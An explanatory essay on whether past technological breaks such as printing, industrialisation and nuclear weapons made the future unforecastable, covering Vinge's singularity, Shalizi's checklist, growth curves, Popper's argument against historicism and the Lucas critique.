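# Historical singularities and prediction walls: do transformative technologies make the future unforecastable?

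## What do "historical singularity" and "prediction wall" mean?

A historical singularity is a past event that, on some accounts, changed human affairs so much that nobody living before it could have forecast life after it. The usual example is the atomic bomb of 1945. A prediction wall, or prediction horizon, is a point in time beyond which forecasts supposedly do no better than guessing. Both ideas owe much to the technological singularity, which is what the American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge held that nobody can know in advance what follows that event. Critics reply that forecasts grow vaguer with distance but never reach a sudden limit, that much stayed predictable across 1945, and that many trends later returned to their earlier course.

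### From mathematics to history

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving well. A simple example is 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at zero because division by zero is undefined. If the function models something real, the singularity marks where the model stops describing it, but doesn't show that the thing itself becomes infinite. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole. *The Singularity* (Brand, 1999) quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that the laws of science and our ability to predict the future break down there.

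The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had already tied singular points to prediction in the nineteenth century, in a passage that appears in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*. He pictured people on a watershed, where the slightest deviation decides which of two valleys they descend into. Prediction fails there for a different reason. The laws of motion still hold, but the forecaster does not know the starting point exactly enough.

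The word "singularity" entered discussions of human history through an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, a mathematician and friend, about how technology kept speeding up and changing the way people live, so that history seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity", after which life could not continue in its familiar form.

"Essential singularity" is a mathematical term. As x approaches 0, 1/x grows steadily in magnitude. Near an essential singularity, however, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so you can infer almost nothing about its value from being near the point. Both men knew this, but Ulam did not explain whether he intended the technical meaning or which of them chose the phrase. The sentence is about whether human affairs could continue in their known form and makes no claim about forecasting.

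On the next page, Ulam wrote that von Neumann used his huge knowledge of ancient history to project events forward by "a sort of analytic continuation" (a method for extending a function beyond the region where it is already known). Most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics that led to the Second World War and about the fighting were right, but he wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately afterwards. Ulam attributed this mistake to an overly rational view of history, possibly due to game theory, and did not suggest that 1945 had made the future unpredictable.

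Vinge supplied the claim about prediction. He first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and the earliest printed use in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his piece in the magazine *Omni* for January 1983. There he compared the coming change to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole and concluded that it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. An author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead, he added, needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back, so that the world stayed intelligible. (It is an odd beginning for an idea that people now illustrate with nuclear weapons: Vinge brought in nuclear war as the thing that would keep the future readable.)

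Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that writers of technically careful science fiction felt "an opaque wall across the future". He defined the singularity as a point where our models must be discarded. He quoted Ulam's sentence as a forerunner of this idea but thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, the essential feature was the arrival of minds greater than ours.

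Vinge's view of how much can be known beyond the wall varied. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, preserved in a predictions database at Elon University, he called things "completely unknowable beyond that point". Replying to a group of critics in 1998, he wrote that a prediction horizon was part of what he meant, but that he had borrowed the word "singularity" for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and "some more complicated description is necessary". He stressed that nothing becomes infinite. He was still drawn to the stronger version, but he called the milder one, that progress would be less knowable than in the past, very credible. In *Vernor Vinge*, a 2003 interview by Blaschke, he returned to the stronger version, calling the world afterwards "intrinsically unknowable".

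In the weaker version, a simple model fails but a more complicated one would work. Forecasting is then difficult, and forecasters may do it badly for a while. There is a prediction wall only in the stronger version, in which no model would work.

The historical use of "singularity" applies the idea to the past instead of the future. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction mentions one form of this use, in which some writers suggest that earlier versions of our own culture could not have predicted our present life, with its internet and mobile phones. If singularities can lie in the past, we can check forecasts against what happened and measure trends.

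### Blocking prediction and changing a trend

Writers on singularities often treat two claims as one. The first is that people could not have used what they knew before an event to forecast what came after it. The second is that the event permanently changed a trend, so that some measurable quantity, such as population or output, never returned to its earlier course. Evidence for the first claim comes from what people knew and forecast before the event, while evidence for the second comes from the decades after it.

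Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, including accelerating change, a prediction horizon, a shift to a new form of organisation and the mid-point of an S-shaped curve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted the field into three schools and pointed out that their strong versions contradict one another. For example, someone who makes predictions for 2099 by extending Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines assumes a smooth and knowable trend, which contradicts the view that such machines make the future absolutely unpredictable.

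An unpredictable event can make forecasts fail for a short period without changing the longer trend. Life expectancy at birth in the United States was about 51 years in 1917. The influenza pandemic cut it to about 39 in 1918, and in 1919 it was back up to about 55. Nobody in 1913 could have forecast the date or size of that drop, but extending the pre-war trend to 1925 would have given a roughly correct figure.

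The reverse also happens, when people can foresee a permanent change. Smallpox had killed people for many centuries when the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign in 1967 to eradicate it within ten years. The last person to catch the disease naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977, some months after the target date. The ten-year figure was arguably as much a goal, backed by money and vaccinators, as a forecast, but people in 1967 could still use it to anticipate roughly when smallpox would end.

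### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Much of the argument concerns the shape of growth, and three shapes matter most. Imagine a town of 1,000 people.

Under *exponential* growth, the town grows at a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time stays the same. At about 3.5 per cent a year, it doubles every 20 years, from 1,000 to 2,000, then 4,000, then 8,000. The equation is x′ = r·x, where x is the town's size, x′ is how fast it is growing and r is the constant rate.

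Under *hyperbolic* growth, the percentage rate itself rises with size. If the town grows at 2.5 per cent a year when it has 1,000 people, 5 per cent when it has 2,000 and 10 per cent when it has 4,000, its first doubling takes 20 years, the next 10, the next 5 and the next two and a half. In symbols, x′ = k·x², where x is the population and k is a constant. The doubling times add up to less than 40 years however many are included, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The exact formula for the population in year t is 40,000/(40 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 40 and is undefined at 40, just as 1/x is at zero.

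Under *logistic* growth, the town grows almost exponentially at first, then slows as it nears a ceiling and levels off, forming an S-shaped curve. The equation in Sandberg's survey is x′ = r(K − x)x, where K is the ceiling. With a ceiling of 9,000 and a suitable r, the town reaches 1,800 at year 20, 3,000 at year 40 and 4,500 at year 60. The inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, is at 4,500, half the ceiling.

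| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| 30 | 2,830 | 4,000 | 2,350 |
| 35 | 3,360 | 8,000 | 2,660 |
| 40 | 4,000 | no value | 3,000 |
| 60 | 8,000 | –2,000 | 4,500 |
| 120 | 64,000 | –500 | 8,000 |

For the first 20 years the columns stay within about a tenth of one another, so a town clerk with slightly unreliable records could not tell which curve the town was on. By year 40 the columns differ widely. The hyperbolic formula gives negative populations after its singularity, which is a good reason not to read such a formula literally. Sandberg quotes the view that these singularities are idealisations that do not occur in reality but foreshadow an abrupt change of regime. Some other process takes over before the date of the singularity, and the formula contains no information about what that process is.

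A momentous change can also happen without acceleration. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which one quantity stays flat while another climbs steadily from far below and passes it. If human ability stays at 100 while machine ability starts at 10 and rises by 3 a year, machines match humans at year 30 and surpass them afterwards. This may astonish onlookers, because they barely notice differences in ability far below the human level, but anyone who knew the two trends could have calculated the date in advance.

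### What a trend can do after a break

A discontinuity and a structural break can each occur without the other. A discontinuity is a jump in a measured quantity far above what its earlier trend implied. A structural break is a change in the relationships that produced the trend, so a model fitted to earlier data stops working.

Suppose the same town is doubling every 20 years when, in year 20, a new industry triples its population almost overnight, from 2,000 to 6,000. The population can then follow any of four courses.

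- **It resumes its old rate from the higher level.** The town has 12,000 people at year 40 and 24,000 at year 60, always three times what the old trend would have given. Its growth rate has reverted and its level has not.
- **It keeps a faster rate.** If the town now doubles every 10 years, it has 24,000 people at year 40 and 96,000 at year 60, and the gap from the old path widens without limit. This can also happen with no jump at all, and is then easy to miss at first.
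- **It levels off.** The town stays at 6,000. The old trend would have reached that size around year 52, so from then on the town is *smaller* than it would have been without its lucky year.
- **It falls back to its old path.** The town shrinks, or stands still until the old trend catches up, and then grows along it. Both the rate and the level have reverted.

People therefore misunderstand each other when one says that a trend "recovered" and means the growth rate, while another means the level. It can also be too early to tell whether a trend will recover. At year 50, a town that has stopped growing permanently and a town that will grow again once its old path catches up both have 6,000 inhabitants, and a chart of the past 30 years can't distinguish them.

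None of the four courses shows whether anyone could have predicted the break. A forecaster might miss a jump completely but, once the new level is known, forecast growth from it very well.

### Why nuclear weapons, and why planners care

Nuclear weapons are the standard case because they combine features that other inventions have only singly. Their arrival can be dated precisely, unlike that of the steam engine, which was spread over a century. Their makers worked in secret, so most people had no warning. The jump in explosive power was large and measurable, and the consequences extended beyond the battlefield to diplomacy and the question of whether civilisation would survive. In military writing, *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* places the detonations of 1945 in a series with the stirrup, firearms and the Industrial Revolution. There are other candidates, however. Forethought's *Preparing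 for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the atomic bomb among past advances alongside penicillin, oral contraceptives, digital computers and the internet, and a planner with a long enough view would have had to allow for all of them.

Anyone who must commit money or effort decades ahead needs to know whether forecasts can allow for extraordinary events. A writer on the forecasting site Metaculus argues that any sufficiently long-range forecast is in effect a forecast of such events, including nuclear war, because life a generation from now probably depends on them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, returned to a famous 1967 book to help a grant-maker think about long-term giving. The same question underlies current disputes about machines that could match people across most intellectual work. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*,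 attribute much of the disagreement over whether such machines would transform society to rival readings of the history of technology, more than to facts about the machines.

If there is a prediction wall, detailed plans for what lies beyond it are wasted effort, but if forecasts only get vaguer, planners can still work with wide ranges and keep their plans flexible. Mistakenly believing in a wall also has drawbacks. Brand, writing for a foundation devoted to long-term thinking, complained that people had begun to treat events a few decades away as unknowable rather than just unknown, and that haste then starts to seem like a virtue.

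## What makes a past event count as a historical singularity?

There are no agreed criteria, and the proposed examples have little in common. In a 2004 talk for the Long Now Foundation, the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling suggested the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses. Fabius Maximus' *Looking at technological singularities in our past & future* lists fire, farming and writing, and also describes the end of the post-war order as a singularity "in a limited sense: we cannot see beyond it". By that standard, any large political uncertainty would qualify, and "singularity" would mean only that we don't know what comes next.

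### Shalizi's checklist

The best-known attempt at something stricter is half a joke. The American statistician Cosma Shalizi took the features that people expect of a future singularity and ticked them off against the past. The singularity had already happened, Shalizi (2010) wrote in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*. It was the industrial revolution, or "the long nineteenth century", and it was over by the close of 1918. The checklist has six entries:

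- Technology grew exponentially yet unpredictably, so that even geniuses could not extrapolate far ahead.
- Human life changed massively and bewilderingly, from ecology to mentality and social organisation.
- Age-old limits of space and time disappeared.
- People embraced a fusion of humanity and machines.
- Vast, inhuman systems of information-processing, communication and control grew up, by which Shalizi meant markets and modern bureaucracies.
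- Those systems expanded relentlessly and drew in more and more of the world.

Shalizi called this a "semi-crank pet notion" and offered no evidence beyond the word "Check" after each entry. Only the entry on technology concerns prediction, and it is slightly puzzling, because exponential growth is among the easiest kinds to extrapolate. Presumably Shalizi meant that the total grew steadily while nobody could tell which inventions would come next or how they would affect people. Somebody in 1830 might have guessed that Britain would be much richer by 1900 without foreseeing the telephone. The other five entries describe how much changed, and could all be true of a change that everyone expected.

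The entry on inhuman systems has a precursor in a 1998 mailing-list debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Damien Sullivan argued that superhuman intelligence already exists in the form of companies. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet Boeing builds them, and its chief executive makes decisions that rest on more thinking than one person could do. Sullivan credited language, money, writing and law, and concluded that, as far as superhuman achievements go, the singularity had already happened. Vinge recalled in the same debate that an audience member at a 1982 artificial-intelligence conference had dated this kind of singularity to centuries earlier, so the idea that the singularity is behind us is about as old as the term.

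The economic historian Brad DeLong (2013) strengthened Shalizi's claim in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* by looking at the work people do. He argued that before 1800, an economy at the end of a century worked much as it had at the beginning, and historians needed "long exposures" of perhaps 500 years to see it change. Now, in the richest cities, few people farm, spin, dig or shape things by hand, and most teach, nurse, entertain or organise one another.

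DeLong, however, did not think the singularity was over by 1918. He divided it into a stage from 1750 to 1870, which opened up the possibilities, and another from 1870 to 2010, which set the pattern for the future. His introduction to a later reposting gives different dates, 1776 to 1914. He called the resulting world only half-made. At least a quarter of the 7.2 billion people then alive still lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had, and only a tenth lived in countries with an income per head above $20,000. The economist J. W. Mason, in *The Singularity Is Over*, sided with Shalizi and added that innovation in the past half-century had been slower than in any 50 years since the late eighteenth century. A reader replied that China was still industrialising.

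They could all be right, since "over" can mean that invention has slowed, that the pattern has settled or that everybody has been through the change. But an event that takes 150 years is a poor example of a prediction wall. Most people who lived through it were born after it began and died before it ended, and by 1850 a visitor to Manchester could see much of what was coming elsewhere. DeLong thought poor countries today are in a similar position, because they can see where development leads, though not which of several possible outcomes they will reach.

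### Senses that come apart

In 1998 the Australian writer Damien Broderick reported three senses of "singularity" that Sandberg had distinguished, well before the longer list of 2009. In *transcension*, people become something more than human and unknowable. Another sense is the *inflexion point* of an S-shaped curve of progress. The third is the *prediction horizon*, or wall, which comes when things have become too strange to follow.

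An inflexion point is almost the opposite of a prediction horizon, because the future should become easier to forecast once growth starts to slow. In his later survey, Sandberg described the inflexion point as a historically very brief transition from a pre-technological state to a maximally advanced one. Shalizi's long nineteenth century fits that description quite well as the steep part of the S-curve, whether or not anyone at the time saw where the curve was going.

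In the same 1998 discussion, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the idea into three claims: technological progress becomes extremely fast (*verticality*), minds greater than ours come into existence (*superintelligence*), and we cannot know what happens beyond some date (*unpredictability*). He then asked whether we should say that there was no singularity, or that Vinge had been wrong about its nature, if the first two claims proved true but life afterwards was predictable. He considered this a purely verbal question, but worth settling to avoid misunderstandings. His division lasted, and Sandberg credited him with the three main groupings in the literature. They correspond closely to the schools in the LessWrong Wiki, which associates accelerating change with Ray Kurzweil, the event horizon with Vinge and the intelligence explosion with I. J. Good.

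Vinge considered verticality only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He supported it with an analogy from the past, which the economist Robin Hanson quoted and disputed. Before humans, life adapted only by natural selection, with the world acting as its own simulator. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they adapt several orders of magnitude faster. Machines that run such simulations even faster would bring another speed-up of the same kind. By this standard, the appearance of humans is the only precedent, and no later invention comes close.

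Applying the word "singularity" to recorded history therefore requires dropping superintelligence from the definition, unless companies count as superintelligences. The remaining criteria are verticality and unpredictability, which need not occur together.

### Four tests and five events

The preceding discussion suggests four tests. A *measured jump* is a discontinuity in some quantity, the historical analogue of verticality. A *change in how most people live* is what DeLong looked for. *Failure of foresight* means that informed contemporaries did not see the consequences coming. *Irreversibility*, which is not on Shalizi's list, is needed to exclude the Black Death. The plague of 1347–1351 made labour scarce and upset the social order, but Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, judged that it did not permanently alter systems of government.

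A failure of foresight is a weaker condition than Bostrom's unpredictability, which requires that nobody could have foreseen the event. Historical evidence can show that nobody did foresee it, but no number of wrong forecasts proves that nobody could have. A single correct forecast, made for good reasons, is enough to refute the stronger claim.

| Event | Measured jump? | Change in how most people live? | Failure of foresight? | Irreversible? |
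|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | No. Population grew over thousands of years | Yes. Most people became farmers | Unknown. Nobody could yet write | Yes. Foraging could not feed the larger population |
| Printing | Yes, in the cost of copying a text | Partly. Most Europeans still could not read in 1600 | Yes. Church authorities welcomed a machine that later helped to split the Church | Yes. Too many towns had presses |
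| Industrial revolution | Yes, but in the growth rate and over decades | Yes. Work moved from fields to factories and offices | Mostly. Malthus was wrong, but Condorcet did better | So far. No industrial country has gone back for long |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, in explosive power, and almost overnight | No. Daily life went on much as before | Partly. A few people expected the bomb, but few expected decades without its use in war | Yes for the knowledge, though states can scrap the weapons |
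| Internet | Yes, in the cost of sending information | Yes, for the majority now online | Partly. Some engineers described online communities in the 1960s | Probably, but it is recent |

The printing entry rests on the fact that the Church was an early customer of a technology later used against it. Some of the first things Gutenberg's press produced, in the 1450s, were indulgences, certificates that the Church sold for the remission of punishment for sins. In 1517 Martin Luther attacked the trade in indulgences, and printers spread the attack across Germany within weeks. The churchmen who had bought the printing could see that it made copying cheap, but they did not foresee what other people would do with cheap copies.

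The main evidence for counting the industrial revolution as a historical singularity is a failed forecast by the English clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus, but the Marquis de Condorcet came far closer to the truth with no better data. In 1798, as Bostrom (2009) summarises it, Malthus argued that the poor could never permanently escape poverty. If their condition improved, more of their children would survive, population would outgrow the food supply, and most people would end up back at subsistence. This described much of earlier history well, but over the next century the population of England and Wales more than tripled while wages rose. Malthus was writing partly against Condorcet, who had expected better farming and industry to support more people in greater comfort, and people eventually to limit their families. It was therefore possible to anticipate the consequences in the 1790s,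 although they were disputed.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests more generally that observers in earlier times might have thought it preposterous that the world economy would one day double several times within a single lifetime. That is probably true, but it is a guess about what people would have thought, and a recorded forecast such as Malthus's is better evidence.

Writers disagree about the internet. Unnamed writers in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction consider it impossible to predict, whereas Broderick, in *Excerpts from The Spike*, called the spread of telephones and satellite positioning "merely additive". He argued that access to them improves the lives of very poor people a little but does not change the world in utterly unpredictable ways. The historical record does not fully support either view. In 1968 the American computer scientists J. C. R. Licklider and Robert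 Taylor described communities of common interest whose members would meet through linked computers. This is a fair description of an internet forum, though they did not foresee how advertising would affect such communities.

Only the industrial revolution does reasonably well in every column, so Shalizi's choice holds up even without his checklist. Nuclear weapons produced the clearest jump, but the case that they changed everyday life is the weakest. Makrehchi writes that they brought a risk on the scale of civilisation while life for the median person continued under deterrence and treaties. Whether that is enough to count as a singularity depends on how much weight one gives to things that could happen but haven't. A weapon that might kill most people in a country tomorrow has certainly changed their prospects, even if their working day is the same.

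### Hindsight, and what we choose to measure

Someone who fills in such a table already knows how the story went, and this distorts the entries in two opposite ways. It makes breaks look sharper than they were, so we count too many singularities. The phrase "industrial revolution", for example, covers several generations of change, and English speakers adopted it widely only in the 1880s, after much of that change had happened. Knowing the story also makes outcomes look inevitable, so we underrate how surprising the real singularities were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, and told some of them how it had ended. They rated that ending as more likely than people who hadn't been told it did, even when Fischhoff asked them to judge as if they didn't know, and even when the ending was false. The best remedy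 is to use forecasts written before the event, but none exist for farming.

The choice of variable matters just as much. Alexander Chislenko, another participant in the 1998 discussion, recalled that people had first watched the population explosion, then energy consumption, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed. Each time, the whole history of the world looked like a preparation for an explosion in the latest quantity, and everyone forgot having felt the same about the last one. His explanation was that at any moment we pay most attention to "the parameters that are just about to peak", because those are the hottest trends. (He had once worked out with his son how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.)

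Vinge agreed with the remark but defended his own interest in computer hardware. He replied that powerful computers have a plausible connection with superhuman intelligence, which is a reason to watch them regardless of fashion. It's a fair answer, and it suggests that anyone studying the past should also identify the mechanism that makes a quantity important before looking for a jump in it. Explosive power per bomb jumped in 1945 but life expectancy did not, so someone who chooses between them afterwards can find a break or avoid one at will.

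Mason claims a slowdown and Kurzweil an acceleration over some of the same decades. Their claims are compatible only because the two men count different things. Sullivan imagined an extreme case in which human beings dissolve into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist records only a modest rise in national output.

### Slow changes and distant dates

Change can take people by surprise even without a measured jump. Farming spread so gradually that perhaps no generation noticed a break, yet a hunter-gatherer could hardly have imagined a city. No single event created the enormous gap between our lives and those of our ancestors from before farming. DeLong once asked his twelve-year-old daughter to describe her day in a letter to those ancestors. She gave up after a paragraph about an iPod, a friend, a minivan and a film, saying that the singularity is in our past. DeLong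 thought she could explain the dancing, the friendship and the strict parents to them, but not much else.

This causes trouble for the test of foresight, because given enough time the future becomes hard to imagine with or without a singularity. Hanson pointed out that most thoughtful people already accept that our descendants a billion years from now are hard to imagine. Vinge's claim was radical because he compressed a comparable transformation into a few years. In the mailing-list debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky made nearly the same point from the other side, writing that people who accept such a transformation over a million years but reject it over decades are merely insisting that it happen at a speed they find comfortable.

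The test should therefore compare forecasts over a fixed horizon, such as whether 50-year forecasts became less accurate than 50-year forecasts had been before. The fact that people in 1450 could not foresee 1850 is not enough, since people in 1050 could not foresee 1450 either. Printing is a curious case by this test because the surprise came two generations after the press. A well-read person in 1450 could have described daily life in 1500 fairly accurately, but would have been badly wrong about 1550, by which time much of northern Europe had left the Catholic Church.

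Another participant in the debate, Michael Lorrey, thought that no fixed date could qualify. He argued that people see further ahead as they advance, so the singularity always stays in their future. He added that, to some of his contemporaries, internet users were already past it. Vinge accepted that someone who had become more than human would see a horizon where we see a singularity. He kept the word "singularity" because "horizon" sounded too much like past technological changes, which the ordinary flexibility of the human mind could absorb. By that reasoning, everything in the table counts as a horizon rather than a singularity.

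### Did institutions catch up?

Makrehchi reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argued that no past transition was a strict singularity, because disruptive changes eventually became governable through new norms and institutions. He prefers to call them phase transitions, meaning changes that are rapid but manageable. Printing took decades to spread and come under control. The industrial revolution came in waves and was limited by politics and resources, and the internet has been constrained by economics, law and human attention.

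He proposes five signs of a real break in present-day artificial intelligence: simple trend models stop predicting performance; systems improve themselves without human oversight; harms grow faster than audits can reduce them; shortages of computing power, energy and data no longer limit progress; and change overwhelms labour markets, schools and law within months, when they would need years to adapt.

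Makrehchi gives a line or two of reasons for each historical event, so his argument is more a classification than a finding. It also concerns what happened after each event, and of his five signs only the failure of trend models bears directly on forecasting. A society can be completely surprised by a change and still cope with it. Parliament passed its first effective Factory Act in 1833, two generations after the first large cotton mills, and it could do so without anyone having predicted the mills because they were there to inspect.

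His list also includes the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops, animals and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492. He says evolving states and markets absorbed it. European states did, but the Aztec and Inca states, whose people could not have known that Europe existed, were gone within about 80 years of Columbus's first voyage.

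## Why would a new technology make the future impossible to forecast?

The Aztecs could not prepare for the Spaniards because they did not know something that millions of people elsewhere knew, but the effects of a new technology can depend on facts that nobody knows yet. The philosopher Karl Popper used this problem to argue against predicting history at all, and his argument does not assume superhuman minds.

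### Discoveries that nobody has made

Popper's target was *historicism*, by which he meant theories, Marxism above all, that claim to find laws of historical development and to foretell the next stage of history from them. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he wrote that he had long considered historicism a poor method but could now refute it on strictly logical grounds. The preface, which naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes at some length, contains an argument in five steps:

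1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can tell us how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of history.
4. It follows that no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. Historicists are therefore pursuing an impossible aim.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper's reason is that we can't know today what we will only discover tomorrow. For example, a doctor in 1900 who could have said which mould kills bacteria, and how to extract the substance responsible, would already have discovered penicillin.

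Popper conceded that this was not a full proof. He had a longer one, published only in 1982, that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. He extended this to whole societies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, and concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. As a rough illustration, a computer that needs a week to finish a calculation can't print the answer on the first day. A faster computer could, so the limit applies to self-prediction. A poor country can often see its technical future in a richer one, as DeLong observed, but societies at the frontier have no such example.

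Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true merely by definition. If "future knowledge" means things we don't yet know, then we don't know them now, but it doesn't follow that we will ever learn any. A professor can truthfully tell students that they don't know the answers they don't know, without showing that the exam contains any questions they can't answer. The objection is logically correct, but it makes little difference to forecasting, since the article accepts that unforeseen discoveries will almost certainly continue.

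The gap between steps 2 and 3 is more serious. If knowledge only *influences* history, ignorance of future knowledge hides only part of history. Popper himself acknowledged that he had refuted prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge affects the outcome, and he left room for economists to predict what will happen under stated conditions. For example, everybody who will be over 70 in 50 years is already over 20, so we can estimate their number fairly well. A medical discovery might make the estimate too low, but the number can't exceed the number of people who are over 20 today.

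Totals are also often easier to forecast than the discoveries behind them. In a talk from the mid-1950s, von Neumann said that the capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, roughly a thousandfold increase in ten years. Anyone could have extended that trend without foreseeing the integrated circuit, first built in 1958. The forecast would have been very rough, however. Over 25 years, doubling every year multiplies capacity by about 34 million, while doubling every two years multiplies it by about 5,800. Forecasters have since tested such extrapolations on the falling costs of many technologies, but we can't tell from Popper's argument how accurate they should be.

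Known physics can also show what is possible before anyone can build it. According to Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), engineers in the early twentieth century who studied the matter were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit, although nobody had the metalworking and engineering skills to make one. They understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures. A rocket's gain in speed equals its exhaust speed times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass. If reaching orbit takes about 9 km/s, including losses, and the exhaust leaves at 3 km/s, the rocket must start out about 20 times as heavy as it ends up. That is very hard for a single vehicle, but if three stages each supply 3 km/s, each needs a mass ratio of only about 2.7.

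Calculations of this kind are most reliable when they show that something can be done. They are less reliable about what *cannot* be done, because a discovery may remove an assumption. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the known sources of energy that the Sun was probably less than 100 million years old. It is about 4.6 billion years old, because it runs on nuclear reactions, which nobody then knew about. (Kelvin did allow for the possibility of an unknown source.)

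### First guesses about society

Forecasters can know that a machine will work and still not know what people will do with it. In his 1955 *Fortune* article *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann wrote that even modest technological changes profoundly transform political and social relationships. He added that experience shows these transformations are "not a priori predictable" and that most contemporary first guesses about them are wrong.

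He gave no list of first guesses and no count, so this is one very well-informed man's impression. If most first guesses are wrong, some are still right, and a planner who takes all of them seriously may be considering the right one without knowing which it is. In 1878 Thomas Edison listed possible uses for his phonograph, with dictating letters first and reproducing music fourth. His first guess was poor, but a reader who had prepared for every use on the list would have been ready for the record industry.

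The same essay is full of von Neumann's own forecasts, mostly for the period up to 1980 or "a few decades" ahead.

| Forecast in 1955 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Energy may become free, like unmetered air | No. Nuclear power reached about 17 per cent of the world's electricity in the 1990s, and customers still paid for it |
| Coal and oil become mainly raw materials for chemicals | No. People still burn most of both |
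| Industry transmutes chemical elements on a large scale | No. Outside reactor fuel, transmutation mostly supplies small quantities of isotopes for medicine and research |
| Computers control industrial processes and help with planning | Yes, and quickly. A Texas refinery was running a unit under computer control by 1959 |
| People intervene in weather and climate on a huge scale | Not deliberately. The United States tried for two decades to weaken hurricanes and gave up in 1983 |
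| Carbon dioxide from coal and oil can warm the whole world | Yes, although he was mainly explaining warming that had already happened |
| Bans on particular technologies are unlikely to succeed | Mixed. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and largely did |

Von Neumann's best forecasts were about computers, which already worked and needed to get cheaper and spread. His worst inferred what would be practical from what physics allows. Fission releases enormous amounts of energy from very little fuel, but fuel was never the main expense. Reactors are costly to build, and he could not have worked out how costly from nuclear physics. He did, however, hedge most of these forecasts with "may" or "probably", and he declined to say whether there would be a war before 1980.

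Most of his forecasts are technical, so his record doesn't directly test his claim about society. It does show that a forecaster can go wrong earlier, by mispredicting the technology itself. Someone who had worked out exactly how free electricity would change politics would still have been wrong about the future, because electricity never became free. He also expected governments to change the climate on purpose, perhaps as a weapon, but the warming that came was a by-product of burning the fuels he thought they would stop burning.

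Von Neumann's advice assumes that some foresight is possible. He recommended a long series of small, correct decisions, taken day by day or year by year, and the qualities of "patience, flexibility, intelligence". Nobody can make such decisions without some idea of their immediate effects. He was therefore doubting long-range social forecasts, and probably first attempts more than later ones, since people can revise a guess once they have seen a technology in use.

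### Relationships that stop holding

Popper argued that astronomers' ability to predict eclipses centuries ahead gives us no reason to think we can predict revolutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his argument, the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, while societies keep changing in ways that don't repeat. Popper also argued that a trend, unlike a law, lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it, so it can't support an unconditional forecast.

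Economists have worked out in detail how those conditions can change. In 1976 Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticised the large statistical models that governments were using to compare policies. Such a model has the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t)),

where y describes the economy, x includes government policy, e is a random shock and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. Economists would estimate θ, put a different policy into x and calculate the result. Lucas objected that θ summarises decisions that people made while they expected the old policy. If the policy changes, people revise their expectations and their decisions, so θ changes too. This is the *Lucas critique*.

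One of his examples concerns consumer spending. Suppose people spend 90 per cent of what they regard as their lasting income and save any temporary windfall. A statistician who sees only total income will then find that spending rises with income at a rate of

0.9 × (variance of lasting income) ÷ (variance of lasting income + variance of temporary income).

Suppose the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity is spread, is 80 for lasting income and 20 for temporary income. The rate is then 0.9 × 80/100 = 0.72, so people with £1,000 more income spend £720 more on average. This pattern may hold for decades. Then the government starts paying irregular one-off bonuses, which raise the variance of temporary income from 20 to 100, and the rate falls to 0.9 × 80/180 = 0.40. The old model still gives £720, but the true figure is now £400.

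People in this example are as predictable as before. They still spend 90 per cent of their lasting income, so an economist who knew this and knew about the bonuses could have calculated the new rate beforehand. The simple model fails but a more complicated one works, which is the milder of Vinge's two meanings. In practice, though, the economist has to know which relationship is the underlying one, and that relationship might change too.

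Lucas was thinking particularly of the Phillips curve, which links higher inflation to lower unemployment. Models fitted to post-war data implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation. But between 1969 and 1975, American unemployment rose from 3.5 to 8.5 per cent and inflation rose from about 5.5 to about 9 per cent. The oil shock of 1973 was partly responsible, so those years aren't a clean test of his theory, but forecasts that relied on the old curve were badly wrong.

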